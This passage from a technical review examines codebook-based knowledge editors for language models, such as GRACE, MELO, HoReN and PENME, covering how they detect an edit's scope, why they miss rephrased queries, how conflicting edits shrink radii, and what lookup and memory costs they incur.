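If $p$ is 0.01 per cent, a single key matches only about one unrelated query in 10,000. With a thousand such keys, the probability that at least one matches an unrelated query is $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5 per cent. With 10,000 keys, it is about 63 per cent. To keep this probability below 1 per cent with 10,000 keys, each key may match no more than about one unrelated query in a million.

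The independence assumption fails for several reasons. Keys cluster because many edits share a subject or sentence pattern. Their regions overlap and catch the same queries, so the total grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Some queries are also more likely to be caught than others. If 1 per cent of queries have a 1 per cent chance of being caught by each key and the rest have no chance, the average is still 0.01 per cent, but misfires can never affect more than 1 per cent of queries, even with 10,000 keys. Finally, the nearest-key rule blocks some matches when radii are unequal, as with keys A and B above.

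HoReN's locality falls as edits accumulate, but by less than the formula predicts. On LLaMA-3.1-8B with zsRE, Fang and colleagues measured a locality of 0.98 after 2,000 edits, 0.96 after 10,000 and 0.89 after 50,000. If the 2 per cent loss after 2,000 edits had compounded independently, locality after 50,000 would have been $0.98^{25}$, or about 0.60. The actual loss still affected about one answer in nine, measured by matching tokens, on questions unrelated to any edit. The paper argues that HoReN scales because adding entries does not move existing decision boundaries. Even if those boundaries stay fixed, new entries add regions where an edit applies.

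The pattern is different on WikiBigEdit, a benchmark built from Wikidata whose locality questions share subjects with the edits. HoReN's locality was 0.682 after 500 edits and fell only to 0.631 after 3,000. If each edit had caused misfires independently, locality would have fallen to about 0.10. So most of the errors probably come from one or a few edits closely related to each question, which are enough to cause a misfire however many other keys the codebook holds. Fang and colleagues also point to the less regular wording of WikiBigEdit's prompts, which makes the hidden states noisier.

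### What a scope detector needs

The basic requirement follows from the Pittsburgh example. For every edit, rephrasings must lie nearer the key than queries out of scope do:

$$\max_{x \in S_i} d(x, k_i) \; < \; \min_{x \notin S_i} d(x, k_i)$$

where $S_i$ is the scope of edit $i$ and $d(x, k_i)$ the distance from the query's vector to the key. Wang and colleagues set a similar goal for WISE, which routes queries by a score that should be high for edits. They want the lowest score among edited queries to be far above the highest among irrelevant ones. But their condition covers only the queries used for editing, so a detector could satisfy it and still miss every rephrasing.

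Editors also need to set the threshold using examples near the boundary. Mitchell and colleagues call an input hard in-scope if finding the right answer from the edit takes some reasoning, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" after an edit that makes him the UK prime minister. They call an input hard out-of-scope if it closely resembles the edit in meaning but should keep its old answer. For an edit about the class of the ship USS Lawrence, they give the example of the same question about USS Sumner. A hard in-scope input often needs a different answer from the edited query, and a codebook with one vector per edit can't supply that answer even when it matches the input to the right edit. The closest equivalent for such a codebook is a distant rephrasing of the edited query, which needs the same answer but is easy to miss.

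Easy out-of-scope examples can make a poor detector look good. In a fact-checking task, SERAC's classifier correctly rejected 99.3 per cent of easy out-of-scope claims but only 70.6 per cent of hard ones. For example, one edit concerned a sports conference's record from 1995 to 2018, and the hard claim concerned the same record up to 2017. Mitchell and colleagues also tested a simple lookup, similar to GRACE, that stored the average hidden state of each edited query and returned the new answer to any query within a fixed distance of it. With ten edits, the lookup changed 5.1 per cent of answers to randomly chosen out-of-scope questions, and 13.2 per cent on a test with harder ones.

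The same concern applies to editing methods without an explicit detector. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits consistently shifted a model's predictions more on lookalike prompts than on other unrelated prompts. It recommends using lookalikes as controls for any method that changes a model's behaviour.

Thresholds set on known examples also tend to work less well on new prompts, because new rephrasings lie farther from the edits and new irrelevant prompts lie closer. On Llama-2-7b, the average distance from PENME's edits to their rephrasings was 0.240 in the training data and 0.254 in the test data, while the average distance to irrelevant prompts fell from 1.436 to 1.379. The averages remain far apart, but the ranges overlap in the test data, where the farthest rephrasing was at 1.59 and the nearest irrelevant prompt at 0.616.

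When many edits are stored, the detector also has to choose the right one. Rizwan and colleagues found that PENME's misfires often involved an edit with an unusually wide radius, which a single distant training rephrasing can cause. They attribute these errors to unequal radii rather than shared words, but their figures suggest that wording still plays some part. On Llama-2-7b, prompts that misfired had a word-overlap score of about 0.27 with the edit they triggered, compared with 0.10 between correctly rejected prompts and their nearest edit.

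A high score for the best match isn't enough to show that the edit applies if other edits score almost as high. In one test of INLAY, raising the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because wrong matches scored above 0.97. Requiring the best match to beat the runner-up by a margin can help. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* reports that a margin of 0.15 raised INLAY's locality from 0.57 to 1.00 with 400 edits in GPT-2 XL. But if a codebook stores several wordings of one question, the runner-up may belong to the same fact, so the margin should apply only between entries with different answers. Otherwise it will reject queries that match well.

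The detector must also be able to reject every stored edit, since a search for the nearest key always returns one. Testing this requires queries to which no edit applies. The INLAY paper tried every available action on 1,689 queries from three datasets, and rejecting every edit was never the only right action. Each query asked about an edited fact, so the old answer was wrong by design. When the paper removed the relevant edit from the store for about half the queries, rejection became the only right action for 52 of them.

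This result shows that a detector's score on rephrasings alone doesn't show whether it would reject anything. The paper goes too far in concluding that current benchmarks cannot measure the decision at all, because CounterFact includes neighbouring prompts that should keep their old answers. The paper itself uses these prompts to measure INLAY's locality, which is 0.82 to 0.83 on three models.

Error rates must not rise as edits accumulate, so a test needs to fill the codebook to its intended size. INLAY's main CounterFact and zsRE results come from a setup that clears the memory before each edit. With only one edit stored, there is no runner-up, so the margin rule that made such a difference at 400 edits has no effect. HoReN's experiments use long sequences of edits, but with one fixed threshold per model. Fang and colleagues list the fixed threshold as a limitation and suggest thresholds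 that adapt to the query or to the region of the codebook it falls in.

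## Keeping thousands of edits in one codebook

Eventually, a new edit will be close to an old one that has a different answer. GRACE then changes the radii of both entries, so the new edit can alter which queries the old one covers.

### Add, expand or split

When a correction comes in, GRACE finds the key nearest to the new query's hidden state. Let $d$ be the distance between them, $\epsilon_i$ the key's current radius, and $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ the starting radius of new entries. The pseudocode of Hartvigsen and colleagues distinguishes three cases:

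1. If $d > \epsilon_i + \epsilon_{\text{init}}$, or if the codebook is empty, GRACE adds an entry with the starting radius. The new region can't overlap that of the nearest key.
2. If the key is closer than that and already leads to the wanted answer, GRACE expands the key's radius. It stores no new key and trains no new vector.
3. If the key is closer than that but leads to a different answer, GRACE splits the space between them. It adds an entry for the new query and gives both entries the radius $d/2$, so that their regions touch without overlapping.

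The paper's text and pseudocode give different rules for expanding the radius. In the text, the radius grows just enough to include the new query, to about $d$. In the pseudocode, it grows to $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_{\text{init}}$. If $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$ are both 1 and a rephrased question is at distance 1.2, the first rule gives a radius of 1.2 and the second a radius of 2. The larger radius covers more future rephrasings, but also a wide band of untested hidden states. Yu and colleagues use the narrower rule in MELO, and Fang and colleagues also used a coverage-based expansion when they ran GRACE as a baseline. Results reported for GRACE may therefore come from codebooks that grow by different rules.

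### How a later edit shrinks an earlier one

Suppose key A has radius 1 and new keys also start with radius 1. A new edit, B, arrives at distance 1.5 from A with a different answer. Since 1.5 is less than 1 + 1, GRACE shrinks both radii to 0.75. A rephrasing of A's question at distance 0.9 from A used to get the corrected answer. It now lies outside A's radius, so the user gets the old, faulty answer again, even though the stored correction hasn't changed.

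The smaller radius excludes rephrasings on every side of A, even one on the far side, 2.4 away from B, that would not have received B's vector anyway. GRACE always looks up the nearest key, so it would have separated the two edits even with both radii left at 1. Shrinking the radii adds caution in the region between the keys, where a query could belong to either edit or to neither.

Expansion makes the damage worse, because an edit that GRACE handles by widening an existing key's radius gets no key of its own. Suppose that before B arrived, a user had reported a second wording of A's question at distance 1.2 from A's key, and GRACE had widened A's radius to cover it. Adding B cuts that radius to 0.75, which no longer covers the second wording. Since that wording was itself an edit, losing it lowers reliability as well as paraphrase generalisation.

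A split can also widen a radius, because the rule uses only the latest conflict. If an earlier split left A with a radius of 0.2, a conflicting edit at distance 1.1 would raise it to 0.55, which might make A overlap the neighbour that caused that earlier split.

### How many entries a codebook needs

Expansion keeps codebooks small when many edits share an answer. Each entry leads to only one answer, so a codebook needs at least as many entries as there are distinct answers.

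| Source | Edits | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hartvigsen and colleagues, zsRE | 1,000 | 137 |
| Hartvigsen and colleagues, court documents | 381 | 252 |
| Hartvigsen and colleagues, biographies | 1,392 | 1,341 |
| Rizwan and colleagues, zsRE | 1,000 | 658 |
| Rizwan and colleagues, CounterFact | 300 | 1,682 |

The 137 keys are a favourable case because the edits included five wordings of each question. In the biographies, every edit has a different target sentence, so GRACE needed a new key for almost all of them. The court documents fall into only 11 topics, so 11 keys could have been enough, but documents on the same topic were often too far apart to share a key.

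Rizwan and colleagues got more entries than edits on CounterFact because they also stored rephrasings, which GRACE and MELO need to recognise other wordings. At 5.6 entries per edit, few entries can have been merged. They attribute the smaller zsRE codebook to the many edits that share an answer. Their appendix gives 1,554 entries for 300 edits instead of 1,682, and they don't explain the difference.

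In the 3,000-edit test by Hartvigsen and colleagues, the number of keys levelled off, partly because later edits often reworded questions already in the codebook. Corrections to different facts would offer fewer chances to merge edits under one key.

### Edit conflicts and forgotten edits

MELO handles new edits much as GRACE does, but it groups nearby keys into clusters. When a conflict shrinks a cluster, MELO deletes any earlier edit that now falls outside it. On zsRE, Yu and colleagues found that a larger starting radius produced fewer clusters but more conflicts, and so more forgotten edits. A wide radius also causes misfires.

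Rizwan and colleagues count these losses in their appendix for the scheme that GRACE and MELO share. With 50 edits, the scheme shrank the radius of 21 entries because of conflicts and forgot 24 edits. With 300 edits, the figures were 268 and 301. The second figure exceeds the number of edits, so it must include stored rephrasings. Six times as many edits led to about twelve times as many losses, as expected if each new entry can conflict with any existing one.

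A further weakness of MELO is that a cluster's centre is the average of its keys, so it moves whenever a key joins. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) counted how often a query later received a different adapter from the one assigned to it during editing. On the court documents, runs with more centre updates had more of these mismatches and lower accuracy on both edited and unedited documents. They blame the moving centres, but they varied the number of updates by changing the cluster radius. The radius also affects matching directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

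GRACE can also lose edits even when the test uses their exact wording. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gave GRACE every test question as an edit and measured 91.1 per cent recall overall, but 0 per cent in two domains and 18 per cent in a third. The paper attributes this to prompts built on the same template lying so close together that a later edit falls inside an existing key's radius and displaces the earlier one. Under the published pseudocode, however, the earlier key would keep a radius of half the distance between the two keys and still match its own query. Recall of 0 per cent suggests that the keys were practically identical, or that the software resolved conflicts differently.

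Long sequences don't always cause such losses. Fang and colleagues found that GRACE's reliability on LLaMA-3.1-8B was still 0.99 after 10,000 zsRE edits, and its paraphrase generalisation stayed between 0.05 and 0.06. The radii covered almost no rephrasings to begin with, so shrinking them could do little harm. Conflicts should do the most harm where an editor covers many wordings, or where many edits share a template, as they do in CounterFact.

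### Rules that leave old entries alone

PENME keeps one entry per edit and no rephrasings. Later edits neither shrink an entry's radius nor delete the entry, so PENME can't lose edits the way GRACE and MELO do. The regions around entries may still overlap, and a rephrasing can still be closer to the wrong edit. Rizwan and colleagues tested PENME with 1,000 to 5,000 edits. On Llama-2-7b and GPT2-XL, paraphrase generalisation and locality fell slightly between 1,000 and 2,000 edits and barely changed after that. They retrained the network that computes the keys for each number of edits, which would be harder to do when corrections arrive one at a time.

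HoReN, which Fang and colleagues tested with up to 50,000 edits, adds a new entry when answers conflict and leaves the old one unchanged. When the answers agree, it trains the existing vector further on the new wording and keeps the key fixed. This could weaken the vector for the first wording, but after 10,000 zsRE edits HoReN still answered 99 per cent of the early edits correctly.

Luo and colleagues' method, SoLA, freezes both the key and the adapter after each edit. It uses a fixed distance threshold of 0.01 for all keys, whereas GRACE started with a radius of 1.0 on the court documents. The two figures come from different layers, but such a narrow threshold should make both conflicts and matches to new wordings rare. The paper's main comparison includes no score for unseen rephrasings. SoLA's average score on the court task was 0.96, against 0.94 for MELO and 0.82 for GRACE, so frozen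 entries can at least preserve edits well.

### Lookup time and memory

Hartvigsen and colleagues measured the effect on speed by making 5,000 edits to T5 using a small radius, which produced about 4,500 entries. The edited model took 1.32 times as long per query as the unedited one. The slowdown didn't grow with the codebook, because a graphics processor can compare a query with all the keys at once. The researchers expect the slowdown to stay constant until the codebook no longer fits in memory.

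The arithmetic in each lookup grows in proportion to the number of entries times the length of a key. With 10,000 keys of 14,336 numbers each, one lookup takes about 143 million multiplications. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications to process one token, so the lookup adds less than 2 per cent to that.

Measured times are much longer than this estimate. With 1,000 edits on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Fang and colleagues report 100 milliseconds per query for both GRACE and HoReN, compared with 30 milliseconds for WISE and for AlphaEdit, which changes the weights and adds no module. On the 32-billion-parameter SEA-LION, GRACE and HoReN took 330 milliseconds, and the other two took 80 to 90. Searching 1,000 keys takes too little computation to explain the gap, so most of it probably comes from how the software runs the lookup. Better code might remove much of the delay.

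Storing fewer entries also makes lookup faster. At 300 edits, Rizwan and colleagues measured lookup times of 0.42 milliseconds for PENME and 2.15 milliseconds for the scheme GRACE and MELO use, which searched about five times as many entries.

Memory use grows linearly when every edit adds an entry. WISE instead reserves a fixed amount of memory at the start, and Fang and colleagues estimate that HoReN's codebook would use more memory than WISE after 14,000 to 15,000 edits. Counting the keys as well would lower that number to about 7,000. Fang and colleagues suggest compressing the keys, sharing parts of the stored vectors, or merging edits with similar meanings. Merging would bring back GRACE's problem with expansion, because several edits would again depend on one entry.

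### Inspecting and removing an edit

An operator can read a codebook as a list of corrections, which is hard to do with changes spread through a weight matrix. The keys are unreadable vectors, so the operator has to save the text of each edited query alongside them. Hartvigsen and colleagues show a key that covers five wordings of a question about who designed the Queen Victoria Building, with the answer George McRae. They also recorded which key, if any, each held-out question matched after every edit. The number of matches stayed stable for some keys but varied widely for others as the codebook changed. Such a log would help an operator find entries that match too many queries.

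Removing an edit means deleting its entry. Luo and colleagues demonstrate this with five zsRE questions. The model originally placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra. After the edit it answered Cancer, and after they deleted the key it answered Hydra again. Three other deletions also restored the original answers, and the one edit they kept continued to work. They call this the first reversible editing in the literature, but Hartvigsen and colleagues had already pointed out that GRACE's edits are easy to undo. The test is small, but the result follows from keeping the model's weights frozen.

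Deleting an entry without side effects is harder in a codebook that merges and splits entries. GRACE's zsRE keys each covered 7.3 edits on average, so deleting one would usually undo several corrections. Deletion also would not restore the radii of neighbouring entries. If an operator deleted B in the example above, A would keep its radius of 0.75 and still miss the rephrasing at 0.9. To get the codebook that would have existed without B, the operator would have to replay the other edits from a log. If entries overlap, a query that used to match the deleted key may now fall within a neighbour's radius and receive that neighbour's answer. Storing one entry per edit avoids the first two problems, and Rizwan and colleagues list easy removal among PENME's advantages.

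### When the same fact changes twice

Suppose an editor has corrected the model's completion of "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" from Boris Johnson to Keir Starmer, and a successor later takes office. The editor submits the same prompt with the new name. The layers below the codebook haven't changed, so the prompt produces the same hidden state, at distance zero from the old key. Because the answers differ, GRACE sets the radius of both entries to half the distance between their keys, which is zero. An entry applies only when the distance from its key is smaller than its radius, so if the software follows the pseudocode literally, neither correction works and the model goes back to answering Boris Johnson.

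The same thing can happen when an editor retries a failed edit. The pseudocode checks the answer that the nearest key produces, not the intended answer. If training didn't find a working vector, a second attempt with the same prompt is therefore treated as a conflict, which sets both radii to zero.

If the second correction uses a different wording, the codebook stores two answers to the same question. When the two keys are 0.4 apart, for example, both radii become 0.2. The original wording still returns Starmer, while the new wording returns his successor.

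Yu and colleagues state that when the same prompt is edited again, the latest answer should prevail. But their three cases for updating MELO's clusters cover only keys outside the nearest cluster's radius, and a repeated prompt will usually fall inside it. HoReN would store a second entry with the same key as the first, so the two would tie on every query and the software's tie-breaking rule would determine which one is used. Fang and colleagues list conflicts between successive versions of a fact as future work.

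The obvious remedy is to overwrite the old entry. This is simple when the prompt is identical, especially in PENME, which would only need to replace a stored string. When the wording is new, the editor must first determine whether the nearby entry concerns the same fact. A conflicting answer could mean that the fact has changed, or that the query is a similarly worded question about a different fact, such as the one about Baffin Island, which should not overwrite the Berkner Island entry. The editor can't distinguish these cases using only the distance and the answer. It could if it also stored each fact's subject and relation, but GRACE stores neither.

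An edited model may give the current answer to a direct question but not to a rephrased one. *PRISM Edit* (2026) proposes a weight editor for facts that change over time and compares it with other methods, including GRACE and WISE. Those two did reasonably well on direct questions but clearly worse on rephrased ones, which the paper attributes to how well new queries match the stored entries.

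## How often rephrased queries are missed, and why

GRACE misses nearly every rephrased query on current left-to-right language models. Its developers reported good results on rephrased questions using T5, which has a separate encoder. Other groups later ran GRACE on a wider range of models.

| Source | Model | Dataset | Edits | Paraphrase generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | zsRE | 1 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
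| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | zsRE | 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | zsRE | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Fang and colleagues | Four models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | zsRE | 100 to 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Rizwan and colleagues | GPT2-XL | zsRE | 1,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| Rizwan and colleagues | T5-small | zsRE | 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.730 |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | CounterFact | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
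| Rizwan and colleagues | GPT2-XL | CounterFact | 2,000 | 0.003 | 0.996 |
| Rizwan and colleagues | T5-small | CounterFact | 2,000 | 0.140 | 0.860 |

Reliability was at least 0.93 in all these runs except those on SEA-LION, one of the four models that Fang and colleagues tested. The trained vectors therefore worked for the original wording, and the method failed to recognise the rephrased queries. The table leaves out one result, a score of 0.000 for Llama-2-7b on zsRE. Reliability in that run was only 0.100 and locality was 0.591, so something probably went wrong with the run itself.

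The rephrasings are not especially hard. Those in zsRE come from back-translation, in which a program translates a question into another language and back, often changing only a few words. After a single edit to LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues found that ROME gave the new answer to 80 per cent of rephrasings, and fine-tuning with EWC did so for 95 per cent. Both methods change the weights, so no lookup has to match the rephrased question to the original, and the model applies the edit to the new wording quite easily.

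*In-Cell Learning* reports that GRACE's recall fell from the 91.1 per cent reported earlier for stored questions to 2.0 per cent for unstored ones. This matched the unedited model's score because no stored edit ever applied. The result shows how narrowly the stored edits applied, but it may understate GRACE's ability to handle rephrasings, since some test questions may have had no reworded counterpart among the edits.

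### Answers the unedited model already gave

A missed query can still get the requested answer if the unedited model already gave it. Wang and colleagues report that the unedited LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.36 on their zsRE questions, the same as GRACE's score on rephrasings after one edit. For Mistral-7B, the unedited model scored 0.39, and GRACE scored 0.36 on rephrasings after one edit.

The relation between the two can be written out. Let $a$ be the share of rephrasings that receive the right edit, and $s$ the share of those that then get the requested answer. Let $m$ be the share that receive a wrong edit, $w$ the share of those that get the requested answer anyway, and $b$ the unedited model's score. Paraphrase generalisation is then

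$$G = a\,s + m\,w + (1 - a - m)\,b$$

This assumes that the unedited model does equally well on matched and unmatched rephrasings. Suppose there are no wrong matches and the right vector works 99 per cent of the time. If GRACE had recognised just one rephrasing in ten, LLaMA-2-7B would have scored $0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.36$, or about 0.42. If GRACE had recognised none, the formula would give 0.36. So the 0.36 is most likely the unedited model's accuracy and not a sign of partial success.

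The later fall is harder to explain. GRACE's score on LLaMA-2-7B was 0.16 after 10 edits, 0.15 after 100, 0.08 after 1,000 and 0.03 after 3,000. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues attribute GRACE's poor generalisation to radii that shrink as edits accumulate, so that rephrasings fall outside them. But a miss leaves the unedited answer in place, so additional misses could lower the score only to about 0.36.

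To reach 0.08, GRACE would have to make the model's answers worse. If a wrong edit never produces the requested answer, the formula requires

$$m \geq 1 - \frac{0.08}{0.36} \approx 0.78$$

so that almost four in five rephrasings receive a vector meant for another question. Some wrong matches are plausible even with a locality of 1.00, because a reworded zsRE question resembles other zsRE edits more than it resembles a question about the golden boot. A share of 78 per cent is hard to reconcile with the appendix, though, which describes rephrasings that match no key at all. A difference in how the evaluation handled one edit and many edits could also have caused the drop. Whatever the cause, the fall from 0.36 to 0.08 doesn't show that GRACE recognised rephrasings well at first and then lost the ability.

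Fang and colleagues found no such decline on LLaMA-3.1-8B, where GRACE's score stayed at 0.05 or 0.06. Their scoring rule helps explain why this is so much lower than 0.36. They let the model write its own answer and measure the share of tokens that match the requested answer at the same position. A model that starts with a wrong word rarely gets the later positions right, so an unedited model is likely to score low.

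On CounterFact, the unedited model's score is even lower, at under 1 per cent. The scores of 0.36 from Wang and colleagues, 0.02 from Fang and colleagues and 0.002 from Rizwan and colleagues could therefore all come from codebooks that matched none of the rephrasings. Measuring what an editor adds requires the unedited model's score on the same rephrasings, under the same scoring rule.

### Why T5 gave such different results

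The T5 results differ from the rest in more ways than the choice of model.

One difference is how many wordings of each question the codebook contained. In the tests by Hartvigsen and colleagues, a held-out query could match any of several stored wordings. Suppose that each stored wording has a one-in-six chance of catching a particular new one, independently of the others. Five stored wordings then catch it with probability

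$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \approx 0.60$$

which happens to be the coverage that Hartvigsen and colleagues found with a starting radius of 0.1. In practice the wordings are not independent, and not every question had five of them stored. But the example shows how a test with several stored wordings can report 60 per cent coverage when a user who reports an error once would get closer to 17. The groups that tested LLaMA and Mistral on zsRE submitted one wording per fact.

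It is unclear whether the codebooks used for the main comparison by Rizwan and colleagues also held rephrasings. If the CounterFact codebooks did, the score of 0.002 on Llama-2-7b is even worse than it looks.

A second difference is the radius. T5-small scored 0.993 on zsRE, but its locality was 0.730. The answers to more than a quarter of the unrelated questions changed, even though those questions have almost nothing in common with the edits, so the keys must have covered a very wide area. GPT2-XL was at the other end of the trade-off between misses and misfires, with a score of 0.010 and a locality of 1.000. The gap between the two scores reflects the reach of the codebooks as much as the difference between the models.

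MELO was a more extreme case in the same comparison. On GPT2-XL with zsRE, it scored 1.000 on rephrasings and 0.004 on locality, so almost every query triggered an edit. One MELO adapter can hold many edits, so it can probably give the right answer even when the lookup barely distinguishes between them. A left-to-right model can therefore get a perfect score on rephrasings without any useful scope detection.

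The software also differed between models. Rizwan and colleagues ran most editors from a shared library, EasyEdit, with its default settings, but used the original developers' code for T5-small because EasyEdit had only limited support for it. The default radii, layers and update rules may therefore have changed along with the model.

An encoder such as T5 may help match rephrased queries to edits, but it clearly isn't enough. T5's score fell from 0.993 on zsRE to 0.140 on CounterFact. Rizwan and colleagues found that an edit and its rephrasing have about the same share of distinct words in common on both datasets (0.399 on zsRE and 0.401 on CounterFact). But edits in zsRE often share an answer, while those in CounterFact often conflict with each other.

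### Does the last token's state represent the question?

Wang and colleagues suggest that GRACE fails on left-to-right models because the last token's hidden state summarizes the prompt's meaning poorly. These models learn to predict the next token, so the last state needs to carry whatever helps with that prediction, and two prompts for the same fact may need different next words.

An example from CounterFact shows how this could happen. The edited prompt is "Thomas Arne died in the city of", and a rephrasing is "Thomas Arne lost their life at". The edited prompt should be followed by the name of a city, while the rephrasing could continue with a city, a building or "the age of". The lookalike "Bill Brandt died in the city of" ends in the same words as the edited prompt and should also be followed by a city. If the vectors mainly reflect what kind of word comes next, the lookalike's vector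 would be closer to the edited prompt's than the rephrasing's would be.

The effect should be strongest in the top layers, where the model is about to turn the state into a prediction. Wang and colleagues tested GRACE in this range, at layer 27 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, as did Fang and colleagues, at layer 29 of 32 in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

In T5's encoder, no state has to predict the next word of the question. Wang and colleagues point to earlier research on representing sentence meaning with such models, and to GRACE's good results with T5. However, the T5 results are weak evidence about the last token, because the number of stored wordings, the radius and the layer changed at the same time.

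Differences in the expected next word do not easily explain why GRACE also misses nearly all rephrasings on zsRE. These differences should matter much less there than for CounterFact's unfinished sentences. For example, the zsRE question "Which continent is Berkner Island in?" and its rephrasing both end in a question mark and call for the name of a continent.

Fang and colleagues tested more directly whether the trouble comes mainly from relying on a single token, by giving GRACE keys that average the states of the last 60 per cent of the prompt's tokens. If it did, averaging should have helped, but it made almost no difference. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, GRACE scored 0.06 to 0.07 with averaged keys, against 0.05 to 0.06 in the main comparison.

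This result doesn't rule out the last-token explanation. GRACE's published settings use a starting radius of 1, and if rephrasings lie far beyond that distance under both kinds of key, neither can match them, even if one represents meaning much better. The result does show that a better choice of token would not be enough to make GRACE recognize rephrased queries. Wang and colleagues cite research that also found averages over tokens to be poor measures of similarity in left-to-right models. It recommends comparing the continuations to which a model assigns high probability after each text.

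A cleaner test would hold the model and the layer fixed, store one wording per question, and compare distances instead of final scores. For each candidate token, it would measure the distances from the key to the rephrasings and to the lookalikes. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* reports a comparison like this for CodeLlama, in which the distances overlap heavily.

### How much shared words explain

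Rizwan and colleagues offer another explanation, that prompts with many words in common lie close together even when they ask about different things. They call this lexical bias. Their evidence is the comparison of edited prompts, rephrasings and lookalikes described earlier, which they ran at every layer. They represented each prompt by the state of the model's special whole-sentence token if it had one, and otherwise by the average of all token states.

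At layer 2, the lookalike was closer to the edit than the rephrasing was in 46 per cent of cases for T5-small, 10 per cent for GPT2-XL and 11 per cent for Llama-2-7b. The rephrasings and lookalikes shared about equally many words with the edits, averaging 0.307 and 0.290 respectively on ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap. If distance depended only on word overlap, each would be closer about half the time.

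T5-small, at 46 per cent, is near that level. Its averaged states at this layer were barely better than chance at distinguishing a rephrased question from a different question in similar words. In the two larger models, the rephrasing was closer to the original question than the different question was in about nine cases out of ten. Shared words still cause some errors, but the vectors mostly reflect the prompt's subject.

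These figures don't match GRACE's failures. On CounterFact, GRACE did best on T5-small, scoring 0.140, compared with 0.003 on GPT2-XL and 0.002 on Llama-2-7b. If close lookalikes were the main cause of missed rephrasings, it should have done worst on T5-small.

The size of the effect doesn't fit either. On Llama-2-7b, the rephrasing was closer than the lookalike in 89 per cent of cases, and in each of those cases some radius would include the one and exclude the other. CounterFact has ten lookalikes per record, which makes the task harder. But even if the ten comparisons were independent, the rephrasing would be closer than all ten with probability

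$$0.89^{10} \approx 0.31$$

The comparisons are probably not independent, since a rephrasing very close to the edit will be closer to it than all ten lookalikes are. This raises the figure further. An editor with a well-chosen radius for each key could therefore recognise at least 30% of rephrasings without matching any lookalikes, whereas GRACE recognised 0.2%.

This comparison is limited because Rizwan and colleagues measured averaged states at layer 2, whereas GRACE normally compares last-token states, often at a much later layer, where lookalikes may be closer. But even if lookalikes were closer than rephrasings in half of all comparisons at that layer, a radius set without regard to lookalikes could still accept every rephrasing. Lookalikes limit only how many rephrasings a radius can accept without misfires, and GRACE almost never misfired on Llama-2-7b, where its locality was 0.997.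 Since it also missed nearly every rephrasing, its radii were too small. Rizwan and colleagues likewise attribute GRACE's low scores to a very low distance threshold.

Word overlap does affect misses, but more mildly. Rizwan and colleagues compared the rephrasings that PENME recognised after training with those it missed. On Llama-2-7b, recognised rephrasings had an overlap of about 0.63 with their edit, and missed ones about 0.50. So the more a user rewords a question, the more likely a miss is. When a missed rephrasing lay closest to some other edit, their word overlap was only about 0.15, so wrong matches of this kind evidently don't come from similar wording.

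### Radii that start too small and then shrink

Wang and colleagues tested whether a larger starting radius would reduce the misses, as it should if small radii cause most of them. They made 15 edits to LLaMA-2-7B with starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and compared each rephrasing's distance from its nearest key with that key's radius. Generalisation stayed low and locality high at every setting.

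A starting radius of 500 can have so little effect because of GRACE's splitting rule. With that radius, any two keys less than 1,000 apart are close enough to conflict, so nearly every new edit triggers a split, and the starting radius lasts only until the next edit.

Wang and colleagues describe the resulting decline as exponential. The published rule alone doesn't produce an exponential decline, because it sets the radius to half the distance between two keys, not half the previous radius. Under that rule, radii should settle at about half the distance between neighbouring edits and then shrink slowly as the codebook fills up. But even a radius of half the distance to a neighbour can be too small to include a rephrased query.

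Let $D$ be the distance from key $k$ to the nearest key $k'$ with a different answer. After a split, a rephrasing $x$ of the first edit matches only if

$$d(x, k) < \frac{D}{2}$$

This condition guarantees that $x$ is closer to $k$ than to $k'$, because the triangle inequality gives $d(x, k') \geq D - d(x, k) > D/2$. The converse doesn't hold, since many rephrasings lie more than $D/2$ from their own key but are still closer to it than to any other.

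Such cases should be common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, where the difference between a rephrasing and its key can point in many directions that have nothing to do with $k'$. If it points at a right angle to the line between the two keys, then

$$d(x, k')^2 = D^2 + d(x, k)^2$$

and the rephrasing is closer to its own key however far away it is. A search for the nearest key would pick the right edit every time, and the radius would then reject it.

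In the Pittsburgh example, which uses invented distances, the rephrasing "Pittsburgh's twin city is" was at distance 3 from the edited prompt and the Portsmouth prompt was at distance 4, so a radius of 3.5 would have separated them. If an editor also corrects Portsmouth's twin city, GRACE reduces both radii to 2 and misses the rephrasing, even though Pittsburgh's key is closer to it than Portsmouth's.

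Shared words therefore do contribute to misses, but less directly than to misfires. Edits built on the same sentence pattern lie close together. When their answers differ, GRACE shrinks their radii, and rephrased queries fall outside them. This requires similar wording only among the edits, not among users' queries. It would also explain T5-small's drop from zsRE to CounterFact.

Splitting can't explain everything, however, because a codebook with one edit has nothing to split. On LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE scored the same as the unedited model after a single edit, so its starting radius must have been too small to catch rephrasings. A larger starting radius would have helped with that edit, but splits would have removed most of the gain as more edits arrived. Raising the starting radius therefore requires changing the splitting rule as well.

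### The edited layer and the length of its vectors

The middle blocks of T5, which Hartvigsen and colleagues found best for recognising held-out wordings, also needed fewer keys to store the same edits. When a layer places several wordings of a question close together, one key can cover them all. Blocks 0 and 6 needed more keys because the wordings were further apart there relative to the radius.

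The layer-by-layer measurements by Rizwan and colleagues point to somewhat earlier layers. In most models, a lookalike beat the rephrasing least often in the early layers, apart from the first. The rate rose through the middle layers and dropped slightly towards the end. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that early layers keep information about each token largely separate, while attention in later layers mixes it. They also suggest that repeated normalisation makes the vectors of the last layers more alike. They did not test these hypotheses separately.

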